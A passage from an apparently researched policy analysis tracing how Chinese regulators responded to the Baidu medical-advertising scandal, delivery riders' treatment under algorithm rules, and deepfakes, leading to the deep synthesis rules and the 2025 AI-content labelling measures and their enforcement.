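On 3 May, the health ministry and the health authorities of the military and the armed police began a separate inquiry into the hospital. It found that the hospital had illegally outsourced departments to a private company and published false advertisements. *Military hospital staff are punished* (Shan and Wang, 2016) reports that the authorities punished ten members of staff. They dismissed two of the hospital's leaders and gave six other people demerits. South China Morning Post's *Baidu ordered to change how it operates by China’s internet watchdog* reported that the authorities also handed two civilians to the police and ended the hospital's partnership with Shanghai Claison Bio-tech, which had provided the treatment. All this took about a week, during which the propaganda authorities were restricting coverage of the hospital.

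The State Council had discouraged this kind of outsourcing in civilian hospitals in 2000, and the health ministry had campaigned against it in 2004, but military hospitals lay outside the ministry's control and continued the practice. In March 2016, the month before Wei died, Xi had announced that the military would gradually stop selling services to civilians. Li writes that progress was slow and that the military announced pilot schemes only after the scandal. The scandal seems to have pushed forward a reform that was already official policy, much as it did with the advertising measures.

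### Baidu's losses

According to Cao and Meng, Baidu said that by 9 May it had stopped listing 2,518 medical institutions and removed 126 million promotional entries. That is about 50,000 entries per institution. Most of these entries were probably the same few advertisements attached to different search terms, so the number of institutions is a better measure of what changed.

The effect on Baidu's business was real but brief. It had 16% fewer advertisers in the third quarter of 2016 than a year earlier, and its finance chief, Jennifer Li, said that the new controls would have a lasting impact, according to Fortune (2016). The next quarter was worse, as Baidu's results show:

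| Fourth quarter of 2016 | Result | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Active advertisers | 452,000 | −18.6% |
| Online marketing revenue | 16.17 billion yuan | −8.2% |
| Revenue per advertiser | 35,400 yuan | +14.2% |
| Total revenue | 18.21 billion yuan | −2.6% |

Part of the fall in revenue was unrelated to medical advertising, because the 2015 figures still included the travel site Qunar. Baidu calculated that, without Qunar, online marketing revenue fell by 6.4% and total revenue was flat. The 83% fall in net income that news reports emphasized is also a poor measure of the cost of the new rules. Adjusted earnings per share rose by 74%, according to Coresight Research.

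By February 2017, Jennifer Li considered the impact of cutting healthcare advertisements "mostly behind us", and Baidu forecast that revenue would grow again in the following quarter. Fortune (2017) reported that Baidu also closed its medical business units or merged them into other teams. Baidu had lost nearly a fifth of its advertisers but a much smaller share of its revenue. The rules therefore cost the company far less revenue than expected from analysts' estimates of its dependence on healthcare.

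### Whether misleading medical advertising declined

On the evening of the order, China Daily's reporters searched Baidu for "infertility", a popular subject with medical advertisers, and found one paid result, clearly marked and separate from the rest. The same search three days earlier had returned a full page of promotions. This is good evidence that Baidu could quickly cut back and label its medical advertising. But the reporters checked only one search term, on a night when Baidu knew it was being watched, so the result is weak evidence that the change lasted.

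Enforcement of the advertising measures had obvious gaps from the start. Two weeks after they took effect, reporters from the *Legal Daily* (2016) found many unlabelled advertisements on WeChat. Zhu Wei, who helped draft the measures, told them that medical advertising was the biggest unsolved problem. Paid listings were now legally advertisements, so each medical listing needed approval from provincial health authorities. Zhu said that search engines carried about a hundred million of these listings, while a province might have two or three reviewers. Song Yahui, a law scholar at Nanjing University whom Li cites, estimated that more than 90% of existing online medical advertisements would have failed such a review. Regulators could not fully enforce the rule without cutting off nearly all medical advertising and seriously harming the private hospitals that depended on it for patients.

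Complaints about Baidu continued. About a year after the scandal, doctors objected that its map service displayed a large hospital group too prominently. The business writer Doug Young described the group as a major advertiser. Baidu blamed a technical fault and promised to fix it. In June 2019 the company was still trying to restore trust in its health content after "a series of scandals" (Wang and Tang, 2019, *Baidu Attempts Medical Content Comeback After Search Result Scandals*). It had signed exclusive deals with more than 60 outside providers of information on symptoms and diseases.

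Li Shijie's paper provides the most systematic evidence on the cap on paid results, but it covers searches for consumer products. He found that under the cap, the search engine's ordering of paid links improved the match between shoppers and sellers in every position except the last. Only the top position raised the search engine's profit. The better matches suggest that a limited number of paid links can help shoppers. Patients differ from shoppers because they often cannot judge a treatment even after buying it.

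This evidence suggests that paid medical listings on Baidu became fewer and easier to recognise, at least for a time, but it does not include the number of patients whom advertisements misled before and after 2016. Total harm may have fallen by less, since advertisers could move to places that regulators watched less closely. When SAIC's successor, the State Administration for Market Regulation, set out to revise the measures, it wrote in an explanatory note that advertising had spread from computers to phones and that long chains of intermediaries made cases hard to investigate. The replacement came into force on 1 May 2023, almost seven years after the interim version, and kept the requirement for officials to review medical advertisements before publication.

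## Recommendation algorithms: how public anger added clauses to a rule already under way

The search rules came eight weeks after the press took up Wei Zexi's death, but the rule on recommendation algorithms took five years, from the party's first public clash with a news app in December 2016 to the final text of 31 December 2021. The treatment of delivery riders became a national issue only in the fourth of those years. Public anger about it added clauses to the rule, but the party's original aim was to control what news people saw.

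### The dispute over Toutiao

ByteDance, which later created TikTok, launched Toutiao in 2012. By 2016 it was China's most popular news app. It also conflicted sharply with official policy, since Xi had said earlier that year that official media must have "the party" as their surname. When Zhang Yiming declared in December that Toutiao needed no editor-in-chief, the *People's Daily* rebutted him without naming the app.

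Sheehan traced the term "algorithmic recommendation" through the state press. Between 2014 and 2016 it appeared in an article every couple of months, usually in passing. From late 2016 it became more common, and many of the articles were about risks. Of the three attacks published on the *People's Daily* website in September 2017, the first blamed vulgar content on algorithms replacing human editors, the second said that readers were stuck in an "information cocoon", and the third accused Toutiao of copyright abuses that hurt creators.

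The penalties then grew heavier. At the summons in December 2017, the Beijing CAC accused Toutiao of running a news platform without a permit and spreading vulgar content. The app then switched its default channel to one called "New Era", after one of Xi's slogans. In January 2018 ByteDance held an event on making algorithms "open and transparent", where an engineer explained how Toutiao worked. This did not satisfy its critics, and in late March state television accused the app of showing users illegal medical advertisements, similar to those that had got Baidu into trouble two years earlier.

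In April the CAC and the broadcasting regulator separately called in Toutiao and a video app, Kuaishou. A few days later the CAC blocked downloads of Toutiao for three weeks and of several other apps for shorter periods. The broadcasting regulator permanently banned Neihan Duanzi, a ByteDance app for sharing jokes and memes. Zhang apologised in public and promised to bring the company's algorithms into line with national values. But none of these penalties placed a lasting duty on ByteDance's competitors.

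### Why control of the news came first

Since 1949 the party had largely decided which stories the media featured, and it could hold a person responsible when an outlet featured the wrong one. At Toutiao no editor chose what to feature, and every user saw different stories. Sheehan considers this the main reason for the later rule.

The intermediate steps support that view. In December 2019 the CAC issued general rules on online content, which divided material into encouraged, discouraged and illegal. Companies had to use their personalisation algorithms to promote encouraged material and resist discouraged material. They also had to adjust lists of hot topics by hand to make them look politically desirable. The rules mentioned a user's right to "make selections" but didn't explain what it meant. An industry committee that the CAC had set up earlier that year drafted a pledge for companies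 and technical requirements for recommendation systems in news and finance. By 2020 it had turned the requirements into a certificate for news apps.

The pandemic slowed this work in the first half of 2020. Sheehan credits the CAC with getting recommendation algorithms onto a list of subjects for regulation, which the Central Committee published that December in an outline of legal reforms for 2020 to 2025. The list came three months after the exposé on riders, so it is weaker evidence than the 2019 work that regulators would have acted without the scandal.

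Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* instead explains the rule as an attempt to address public discontent over price discrimination and the exploitation of delivery workers. That motive fits two of the rule's 35 articles well, but it does not explain why companies must promote "mainstream value orientations" on their home pages, or why the registry the rule created covers algorithms that can sway public opinion or mobilise people.

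Other worries about content also influenced the draft. Global Times' *China’s cyberspace regulator solicits public opinion on algorithm management* (2021) linked it to a campaign against a fan culture in which talent agencies and social media platforms had manipulated online rankings to promote celebrities. The draft banned fake likes and rigged lists of popular topics.

### From a magazine article to Article 20

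The exposé on delivery riders, "Delivery Workers, Trapped in the System", appeared in September 2020 in *Renwu* ("People"), a magazine under a state-owned publishing house. About 6 million people were then delivering food for Chinese apps, and Meituan and Ele.me together had 98% of the market. Their software assigned orders, set delivery times, chose routes and calculated pay for each trip. Competition had led both companies to cut delivery times and pay as far as they could.

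The article described riders who ran red lights and rode against traffic to avoid being late. In one scene a rider darts into a junction seconds before the light turns green, and a bus kills him. A second rider sees the body but does not stop, because his own order is late. *Renwu* also explained how the system worked, drawing on years of surveys by sociologists such as Sun Ping. Readers could therefore blame the deaths on software that two companies controlled.

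The platforms responded quickly with small changes. Ele.me let customers choose to wait five more minutes, and Meituan added eight minutes of flexible time. Many commentators objected that this moved the burden to customers. A leading television anchor told the platforms to treat riders as "people, not machines" and called for more government oversight. Newspapers linked to different parts of the state proposed different remedies, ranging from algorithm changes to new contracts between platforms and workers.

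Official policy followed both approaches, but only after ten months:

| Date in 2021 | Document | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|
| 7 July | State Council statement on platform workers | Better algorithms for assigning orders and setting pay |
| Mid-July | Guidance from eight bodies led by the labour ministry | Labour protections for riders, drivers and other platform workers |
| 26 July | Guidance from seven agencies led by the market regulator | Minimum wage, social insurance and looser delivery deadlines |
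| 27 August | CAC draft rule on recommendation algorithms | Protection of workers whose work is scheduled by algorithm |

The second document attracted less attention than the third but had a much wider scope. It also covered ride-hailing drivers, truck drivers and online marketers, according to Pekingnology's *(New) labor rules for gig workers & Big Tech in China*. Xinhua's *Chinese market regulator improves protection of food delivery workers* (2021) names the CAC among the issuers of the 26 July guidance, so the CAC had co-issued a text on delivery algorithms a month before it published its own draft. The advisers who traced the worker clause to the *Renwu* article and the outcry may still be right, but the drafters also had recent labour policy to draw on.

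Sheehan gives two conflicting accounts of when the worker clause appeared, but the August draft already had it. The clause is Article 17 in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021). *How China Wants to Tame Tech's Use of Algorithms* (Schoenmakers, 2021), a report from the time, also describes the draft as covering the way companies "govern gig workers".

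The draft required companies that dispatch work to fulfil their duty to protect workers' rights and to improve their algorithms for assigning orders, setting pay and working time, and deciding rewards and penalties. The final Article 20 puts workers' rights first and names two of them, the right to be paid and the right to rest and holidays. The public comments and the talks with other ministries that autumn can explain at most this change of emphasis. Both Chinese texts mention penalties, though the English translations have only "rewards", so the clause covered fines for late deliveries, a common complaint among riders, from the start.

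### Anger over prices

Chinese internet users had also long complained that platforms used their data to charge regular customers more. This anger had no equivalent of the *Renwu* article. Reuters (2021) reported that early in 2021 the China Consumers Association accused internet companies of misusing personal data and "bullying" people into purchases, and that state media then repeatedly called for regulation. The association's complaint overlaps with price discrimination but is broader.

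Legislators had already dealt with the problem. A Chinese commentary translated by CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes the country's e-commerce and consumer protection laws as early responses to such pricing and other abuses of algorithms. The legislature also passed a personal data law on 20 August 2021, a week before the CAC published its draft. Article 18 of the draft barred companies from using customers' preferences and buying habits to set unreasonably different prices or terms. It became Article 21 of the final rule with little change apart from an added reference to consumers' right to fair trading.

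In his earlier paper, Sheehan links the pricing clause to the 2021 crackdown on large technology companies. No adviser is on record attributing the clause to a scandal. Public anger probably helped make pricing a target, but the evidence is weaker than in the riders' case because the crackdown and the earlier laws could have produced the clause without that anger.

### What changed between the draft and the final text

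The CAC approved the final text internally on 16 November 2021, less than three months after publishing the draft, and the rule took effect on 1 March 2022. Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022) translated the final text and listed the main changes from the draft in *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*. Comparing the two texts reveals several other changes.

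| Subject | Draft, 27 August 2021 | Final text, 31 December 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | CAC alone | CAC, industry ministry, police ministry and market regulator |
| Scope | Algorithms that provide "information content" to users | Algorithms that provide "information" to users |
| Workers | General duty to protect their rights (Article 17) | Names pay, rest and holidays (Article 20) |
| Competition | No rigging of rankings or search results for self-preferencing or unfair competition (part of Article 13) | Separate ban on monopolistic or unfair conduct and on obstructing other companies' services (Article 15) |
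| News | No separate article | News services need a licence and may not generate fake news (Article 13) |
| Older users | No provision | Services must suit their needs and help protect them from fraud (Article 19) |
| User profiles | No discriminatory or biased tags (Article 10) | Ban removed |
| Explanations | Users who believe an algorithm seriously affects them can demand an explanation and a remedy (Article 15) | Companies must explain serious effects and bear liability "according to the law" (Article 17) |
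| Clear ranking rules | Required (Article 12) | Encouraged (Article 12) |
| Internal controls | Review of algorithms, data security and other systems (Article 7) | Adds ethics review and measures against fraud (Article 7) |
| Fines | 5,000–30,000 yuan | 10,000–100,000 yuan |

The draft already contained a narrower ban on unfair competition, although Sheehan presents the ban as new. The final text widened it and gave it its own article, which fits his explanation that the market regulator asked for it. The new article on news came from the CAC's older concerns, and its ban on fake news repeats one in the 2019 audiovisual rule. The final text also removed some protection for users by dropping the ban on discriminatory tags and making clear ranking rules optional.

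The broader wording made it easier to fit work scheduling into a rule that had begun with news feeds, since an order sent to a delivery rider is information but hardly "content".

The higher fines do not apply to the worker or pricing clauses. Article 32 requires regulators to punish breaches of those clauses under whatever other laws and rules cover the matter, and the draft had the same gap. A company that fails to let users switch off recommendations can be fined under the rule itself, but one that sets dangerous delivery times can be fined only if some other law forbids them.

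### Deadlines and late fines

On 10 September 2021, about six weeks after the July guidance, Meituan published details of how it sets delivery times, according to Caixin Global's *Meituan Offers Glimpse Into How Takeout Delivery Times Are Set* (2021). In its later filing with the registry, the company said it calculates four estimates for each order and uses the longest. An engineering manager at one of the platforms told Sheehan in July 2022 that changing the delivery algorithm had become a top priority. The companies evidently took the new requirements seriously, but the longest of four estimates can still be too short if all four are based on past trips by riders who were speeding.

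Late fines took much longer to disappear. *骑手超时罚款退场！18家平台完成算法协商* (Zhao, 2026) reports that in 2022 Meituan began replacing them with a system of service stars for its dedicated riders, who work for local contractors. The company did not start a trial for crowdsourced riders, who sign up individually and choose their own hours, until December 2024, in Quanzhou. By Meituan's own figures, crowdsourced riders rose from 64% of its active riders in 2022 to 72% in 2024 (*National Business Daily*, 2026).

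In 2025 Meituan extended its points system for riders, modelled on the one for driving licences, to the whole country. Riders lose points instead of money for late deliveries, but those who lose too many must take training or stop accepting orders for a time. Repeated lateness can therefore still reduce a rider's income.

The next change came in late July 2026, when Suzhou became the first city where delivery apps stopped the clock while riders waited at a red light. Wuxi followed on 17 August, covering all 4,253 of its junctions with traffic lights, *China Newsweek* (2026) reported. A rider had suggested something similar on Meituan's forum in 2022. Three platforms agreed to a trial in parts of Beijing from September. Under the other terms, listed in *等红灯不计入外卖配送时长 北京部分区域9月试运行* (Liu, 2026), the platforms would calculate delivery times from an average speed of no more than 15 km/h and stop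 marking riders down when a restaurant was slow.

These measures deal directly with the behaviour that *Renwu* described in 2020, and riders quoted in state media say the measures help. In Xinhua's *From deadlines to rest stops* (2026), a rider in Tianjin says that orders with a normal limit of 30 minutes were given about 50 minutes in heavy rain. *China Newsweek* doubts that such fixes can remove the pressure as long as riders must carry several orders at once to earn enough and platforms keep shortening delivery times based on the fastest past deliveries.

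### Enforcement by negotiation

Wang Bo, who heads online trade supervision at Beijing's market regulator, explained on China Central Television (2026) why delivery algorithms are hard to police. Platforms treat the core code as a trade secret, and it runs to millions of lines, too many for officials to work through quickly. The law also does not specify whether a delivery should take 25, 30 or 40 minutes, and officials risk harming the industry if they step in too early. The regulator had therefore chosen to negotiate with platforms and riders. The lack of a legal time standard follows from the wording of Article 20, which requires platforms to improve their algorithms without setting any standard.

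Officials in Shanghai took a similar approach in 2025, jointly pressing three platforms to revise their rules on safety, pay and working hours. Shanghai's market regulator (2026) told local legislators that the officials used a voluntary national standard as their benchmark.

In March 2026, the official trade union federation, the labour ministry and two business associations set out a procedure for negotiating over algorithms. By 10 November, 18 large platforms in delivery, ride-hailing, couriers and road freight had signed agreements covering more than 25 million workers, as Xinhua's *超2500万人受益！平台劳动规则变了* (2026) also reported. Meituan and Alibaba's delivery service, Taobao Flash Shopping, promised to abolish late fines. Two ride-hailing companies wrote the local hourly minimum wage into their agreements. Zhao writes that earlier guidance had been a "soft constraint" which companies applied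 unevenly, partly because the first to change risked losing out to competitors. Signing together reduces that problem. The agreements are too recent to show whether platforms will keep to them, and the official union represented the riders, since police had arrested people who organised riders independently.

Binding labour rules are still in draft. In October 2026 the labour ministry published 54 draft articles covering minimum pay, rest, fines and algorithmic decisions. They would form the first departmental rule specifically on the rights of platform workers, according to *China Unveils First Nationwide Labor Rules to Protect Gig Economy Workers* (Tang, 2026). The scandal led to a clause in a CAC rule within 16 months, but the labour ministry took six years to propose a full rule of its own.

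Injury insurance has advanced further. The government had asked platforms to take part in social insurance in its July 2021 guidance, and it began testing a scheme for work injuries in 2022. The scheme covers riders while they carry out an order, even without an employment contract, and riders pay nothing. Xinhua's *From algorithms to social protection* (2026) reports that the scheme went nationwide on 1 July 2026 and had 34.59 million members by the end of that month, including workers in other platform jobs. One rider who had injured his knee was entitled to about 28,000 yuan.

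### Pay, hours and accidents

Riders' pay has depended more on competition between platforms than on rules about algorithms. In the summer of 2025, a price war led to a surge in subsidised orders, and many new riders joined. They were still working a year later, after the subsidies had ended. More than ten riders in Beijing told *National Business Daily* in July 2026 that their incomes had fallen by between a third and a half. One said his average had dropped from 8–9 yuan per order to 3–4. Another had earned 124 yuan in seven hours, or less than 18 yuan an hour. The interviews cover only one city and compare incomes with an unusually good year, but they show that a more lenient deadline does little to help a rider who cannot get enough orders.

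Article 20 mentions rest but does not limit working hours. Meituan set its own limit. Its app suggests a break after eight hours and logs the rider off after twelve, according to Phoenix Tech (2026). The app counts only time with an order in hand, so the working day can be longer than twelve hours, and riders can switch to a competitor's app when the time is up.

Evidence on accidents is also discouraging. An editorial in the *Beijing News* (2026) recalled that in October 2025, four years after the guidance against "the strictest algorithm", the police ministry's traffic bureau warned that traffic violations by riders were common in large cities and that accident rates were high. China Central Television (2026) described a rider's death in Guangzhou in January 2026 and another in Dongguan in April. Police held both riders mainly responsible. In Guangzhou they also detained the manager of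 the delivery station, where several riders had illegally modified their bikes or ridden through red lights. The network's report mentions no action against a platform over its delivery times.

None of this evidence compares accident rates before and after the 2021 rule. The most hopeful figure comes from Beijing, where 16 fewer people died in e-bike accidents in the two and a half months after new traffic rules took effect on 1 May 2026 than in the same period of 2025. That figure, reported by *Beijing News*, covers everyone on an e-bike, not only delivery riders. Helmet use rose from about 45% to 90% over the same period, and the red-light trial had not yet begun, so helmets and stricter policing are more likely explanations than less demanding algorithms.

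## Face-swapping apps and deep synthesis: how quick rules are replaced by detailed ones

The CAC dealt with delivery riders in one article of one rule and left the details to other bodies. But it has issued rules on faked video several times since 2019, and they have become steadily more specific. The earliest measures followed a celebrity clip and a popular app, while the later ones, which contain most of companies' current duties, came without a comparable scandal.

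### A television clip and the likeness clause

In February 2019 an internet user who called himself "Face Change Bro" posted a short scene from the 1994 television series *Legend of the Condor Heroes*. He had used AI to replace the face of one actress, Athena Chu, with that of another, Yang Mi. The clip went viral, and users argued about copyright, actors' incomes and the ethics of AI. He removed it and apologised within two days.

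That April, legislators announced a civil code amendment that banned violating a person's likeness rights by "using information technology fabrication". According to Sheehan, they said that "some ministries" had raised the issue and wanted the code to cover face-swapping. Legislators may therefore have learned of the clip from officials who were already worried about deepfakes, which are realistic images or sounds made with AI. State media had first mentioned deepfakes in August 2018, in an article about an American military research project to detect them.

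Sheehan dates the formal adoption of the amendment to June 2019, but the legislature did not pass the civil code until May 2020, so the quickly announced rule took almost another year to become law. The clause also solved only part of the problem. It let people object to a fake that used their own face, but it did not require the makers of face-swapping software to mark its output. It also did not help against a fake video of a flood or an explosion that used nobody's likeness.

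### Zao and the audiovisual rules

The social networking company Momo released the app Zao on Friday 30 August 2019. A user uploaded a single selfie, and Zao put that face on a film star in a famous scene. By Sunday it was the most downloaded free entertainment app in Apple's Chinese store, according to MIT Technology Review. Mo and Qian (2019) reported in *WeChat Blocks Viral Face-Swapping App Zao* that Tencent had by then also blocked links to Zao's videos on WeChat, which it owns.

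Many complaints were about the user agreement, which gave Zao free, permanent and worldwide use of people's photos and videos and let the company pass that right to others without asking. The industry ministry summoned Momo within days. China Daily's *Experts* (2019) reports that the ministry told the company to review its user agreements, protect personal data, assess the security of new technology and prevent fraudsters from exploiting the app. CGTN's *Deepfake app ZAO incurs inquiry from Beijing* (2019) says the CAC held the talks, but the statement it quotes came from the ministry. The Diplomat later wrote that regulators had ordered the app off the shelves, which was not among the demands the ministry announced.

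The CAC, the culture ministry and the broadcasting regulator issued their rules on online audio and video on 18 November, 80 days after Zao's release. They sent the text to companies first and put it on the CAC's website about a week later, according to The Japan Times (2019). China Justice Observer's summary says the rules required services and users to put "conspicuous marks" on unreal audio and video made with deep learning or virtual reality, and banned them from using these technologies for false news. China Law & Practice's *Provisions for the Administration of Online Audio and Video Information Services* (2020) notes that services also had to refute any rumours their users spread with such tools and report the matter to the authorities.

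These duties had little to do with the main complaint about Zao, which was over what a company could do with users' faces. The CAC wrote mostly about content that might deceive an audience, though press coverage of the app had also raised the risk of misinformation. As with Baidu in 2016, the CAC treated a consumer scandal as a content problem. Legislators dealt with personal data more fully in the law of August 2021.

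The audiovisual rules were a stopgap. They did not define how large or clear a mark had to be, and they left out text and still images. They also did not specify exactly what a platform had to do with an unmarked fake. The CAC's recommendation algorithm rule filled that last gap by requiring platforms to label any unmarked synthetic content they found before letting it spread further.

### How "deepfakes" became "deep synthesis"

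Work on a fuller rule began soon after the stopgap. In January 2020 the industry committee that the CAC had commissioned asked companies for examples of software that made or detected deepfakes. It also started drafting tests for detection tools. The party's Central Committee still used the term "deepfakes" when it listed the subject for regulation that December, but the CAC's draft of January 2022 called it "deep synthesis".

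The new term came from Tencent. In May 2020 the company's policy think tank, Tencent Research Institute, published a report on the commercial prospects of AI-generated content. Tencent had reason to fear a strict rule, because its streaming services, film studio and online games could all use the technology. The institute wrote that applying the word "deepfake" to all AI-generated content was "amateur and unscientific", and proposed "deep synthesis" as a neutral alternative. It acknowledged the dangers of fraud, misinformation and election interference, and surveyed American and European bills on deepfakes, but advised governments not to rush. Cheng Mingxia, a manager at the institute, had taken a similar view of Zao, telling China Daily that the app "seems to really make people happy" despite its controversial terms.

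State media had never used the term "deep synthesis" before Tencent's report, according to Sheehan, and it came into some use over the next eighteen months. This is good evidence that the CAC's term came from Tencent, but much weaker evidence of lobbying, because the drafters may have picked it up from other experts without any pressure from Tencent. The CAC's own explanatory article, however, presented the draft as a response to the Central Committee's call for rules on deepfakes.

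The new name covered far more than the old one. Regulators had mostly been thinking about swapped faces, but Tencent wanted to show the technology's many uses, so its report also discussed other kinds of AI-generated media. The CAC then adopted a definition that included text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. Sheehan suggests that the report may have partly backfired on Tencent by producing a milder but broader rule. He adds that the CAC may have planned a broad rule anyway. The 2019 rules partly support this, since they already covered virtual reality and any unreal video made with deep learning. Text was the largest addition. The CAC and its partners signed the final rules on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so China already had a binding rule on AI-written text when chatbots became popular.

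### What the deep synthesis rules settled

The CAC, the industry ministry and the police ministry all signed the final rules, which took effect on 10 January 2023. By then officials had seen more serious harm than the face-swapping of an actress. According to The Diplomat, the authorities found in 2021 that criminals had turned photos from the internet into moving faces and used them to register online payment accounts.

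The rules introduced two kinds of label. Companies had to put a technical mark that users would not notice on everything their software generated or edited. They also had to add a conspicuous label when the content might confuse or mislead the public. Article 17 lists the services that need this second label. In CYRILLA's translation, the list ends with a general category for services that generate or significantly alter information. Other services only had to offer users a way to add a label. Article 18 bans anyone from deleting, altering or hiding the labels.

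Another provision addressed the problem Face Change Bro had raised. It required companies whose software edits faces or voices to remind users to get consent from the person they were imitating. Companies also had to review what users typed and what the software produced, and some had to file their algorithms with the registry.

The rules did not say what a label should look like or which details the hidden mark should contain. Without a common format, a platform might not be able to read a mark made by another company's software. TC260 began to supply these details in August 2023 with a draft guide for generative AI services. According to Akin Gump's *Technical Committee Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standards* (2023), the words "AI-generated" or similar had to stay on display, with text at least 20 pixels high or covering at least 0.3% of the screen. The committee gave the public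 three days to comment.

### The labelling measures of 2025

On 14 March 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the industry ministry, the police ministry and the broadcasting regulator published the *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The measures came into force on 1 September, along with a mandatory technical standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025). According to Qian's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), a study from the Oxford China Policy Lab, this was China's first mandatory national standard on AI.

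| Rule | In force from | Content covered | Who has to act | How precisely it defines a label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiovisual rules | 1 January 2020 | Unreal audio and video made with deep learning or virtual reality | Audio and video services and their users | "Conspicuous", with no technical details |
| Recommendation algorithm rule | 1 March 2022 | Unmarked synthetic content that platforms find | Platforms | Conspicuous, with no technical details |
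| Deep synthesis rules | 10 January 2023 | Text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes | Mainly companies that generate or edit content | A hidden mark on everything and a visible label on misleading content, with no set format |
| Labelling measures and standard | 1 September 2025 | Anything that AI generates or synthesises | Generators, app stores, platforms and users | Sizes and positions for visible labels, and set contents for hidden ones |

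The newer texts mostly add to the older ones. The deep synthesis rules remain the legal basis for labelling, while the 2025 measures specify how to do it. The 2019 rules still apply to audio and video that the new measures do not fully cover. Companies therefore have to comply with several sets of rules at once.

Sheehan thinks regulators often follow this kind of sequence deliberately, because it lets them try something quickly and then build on what works. The history of labelling only partly supports him. The CAC had more than two years to learn from the audiovisual rules before it published the deep synthesis draft, yet companies had no usable definition of a label until TC260 wrote one. Regulators who lacked technical expertise would have produced much the same sequence even without such a plan.

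### One video, from the app to the viewer

Someone might ask an AI app for a clip of a flooded street and post it on a short-video platform. The app must put a visible label on the clip because viewers might believe the flood is real. It must also add a hidden identifier to the metadata, the descriptive information stored in the file. The identifier records that AI made the clip, along with the provider's name or code and a number for that piece of content. All AI-generated content must carry the hidden identifier, even if nobody could mistake it for the real thing.

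The user can ask for a copy without the visible label, perhaps for professional work. The app may provide one if the user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling the clip, but the app must keep a record for at least six months. The hidden identifier must stay in the file.

When the user uploads the clip, the platform must offer a way to declare that AI made it, and the user must make that declaration. The platform also checks the file. Zhang Jiyu, a law scholar at Renmin University, explains in Huanqiu's *@内容创作者 明起AI生成内容必须“亮明身份”* that a platform may label a clip AI-generated if it finds the hidden identifier, but may only label it "suspected" if it relies on algorithmic detection.

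| What the platform finds | What viewers should see |
|---|---|
| A hidden identifier | A label that the clip is AI-generated |
| No identifier, but a declaration by the user | A label based on the declaration |
| Neither, but signs of AI in the picture or sound | A warning that the clip may be AI-generated |
| Nothing | No label |

Content can easily end up in the last row. Taking a screenshot, converting the file or re-exporting it from editing software can erase the metadata. If the user also crops out the visible label and declares nothing, the platform has only its detection software and human reviewers.

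An intact identifier can help investigators find the source of a fake. Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026) cites researchers at Xi'an Jiaotong University who said that investigators in a cross-border case of AI-generated fake news traced responsibility in 12 hours, compared with an average of 72. This is only one case, and a careful fraudster would have removed the identifier.

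### The harms behind the 2025 measures

Officials justified the measures in general terms. A CAC official said that generative AI had helped spread false information and harm the online environment, and that there had been widespread calls for faster legislation. Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* quotes the formal aims, which include promoting the healthy development of AI and protecting the rights of citizens and organisations. These statements did not name a particular fraud, impersonation or fake disaster image.

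The press gave more concrete examples when the measures took effect. Zheng, in *拧紧AI生成内容“安全阀” 今日起新规落地实施*, mentions AI-written rumours, fake celebrities selling goods, and fraudsters who imitate faces and voices. The article opens with a harmless example, a video of rabbits on a trampoline that was played more than 100 million times before someone noticed it was AI-generated. Huanqiu's *9月1日起 这些AI内容必须打标识* describes livestream hosts who sold chilli seeds in front of footage of enormous peppers hanging in neat rows. One shot showed a farmer picking them in almost knee-deep water, and a security expert thought the footage was probably AI-generated. These articles show how journalists explained the measures to the public, but they are weak evidence of what had motivated the drafters months earlier.

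Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI-Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025) notes that Lei Jun, the founder of the electronics company Xiaomi, and the actor Jin Dong also called for laws on AI content in March 2025. The authorities had already issued the technical standard on 28 February, so these appeals came too late to start the process. Repeated complaints about fraud and impersonation probably kept labelling on the agenda, but no single scandal explains the timing of the 2025 measures the way Zao explains the timing of the 2019 rules.

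### Penalties for missing labels

The CAC began to enforce the measures within three months. On 25 November 2025 it announced warnings, rectification orders and removals from app stores, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China imposed warnings, rectification orders and app-store removals*.

On 28 April 2026 the CAC named three ByteDance products: the video editor CapCut, the character chat app Catbox and the image and video generator Dreamina. Jiang (2026) reports in *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* that local offices summoned the operators, issued warnings, ordered corrections and punished the staff responsible. Reuters noted that the CAC gave no details of the penalties, so it is unclear whether regulators objected to Dreamina giving free users watermarked videos and paying users unwatermarked ones, a practice Qian describes.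 The measures allow copies without visible labels under certain conditions and do not forbid companies from charging for them.

In a case that the CAC published on 15 September, the regulator took a smaller company's product offline. The company, based in Sichuan, ran a mini-program, a small app inside WeChat, for AI chat and image generation. According to *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (HexCode, 2026), the company had added neither visible labels nor hidden identifiers, and exported files carried no visible label either. It had also skipped a required security assessment. Because there were several violations, the case does not show how the regulator would penalise missing labels alone.

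The police pursue people who make harmful fakes. In August 2026 they publicised 14 cases of online rumours about businesses, according to Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026). In two cases, men used AI to make videos of car crashes that never happened. In a third, a man falsely claimed that a carmaker's genuine video of a drifting car was AI-generated, a rumour that labels on fake videos would not have prevented.

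Regulators have also begun to tighten the labelling duty. The 2025 measures told users to declare AI content, but users could publish without doing so. In May 2026 regulators ordered short-video platforms to introduce six kinds of compulsory label, including one for AI-generated material and one for fictional scenes. MLex reports that users now have to choose a label before they can publish. Platforms had until the end of May to build this function and have until December to crack down on unlabelled videos and clean up their existing libraries.

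### Why the totals say little about compliance

The authorities publish large enforcement totals. TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content* (2026) reports the totals for February, MLex's *China's platforms purge 37,000 noncompliant clips in content labeling crackdown* (2026) those for March, and Yicai Global (2026) those for the year to mid-May. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports the largest totals, which come from a special campaign against the misuse of AI.

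| Announced in 2026 | Items removed | Accounts punished | What the total includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 543,000 | 13,421 | Unlabelled AI content, including invented events and impersonation |
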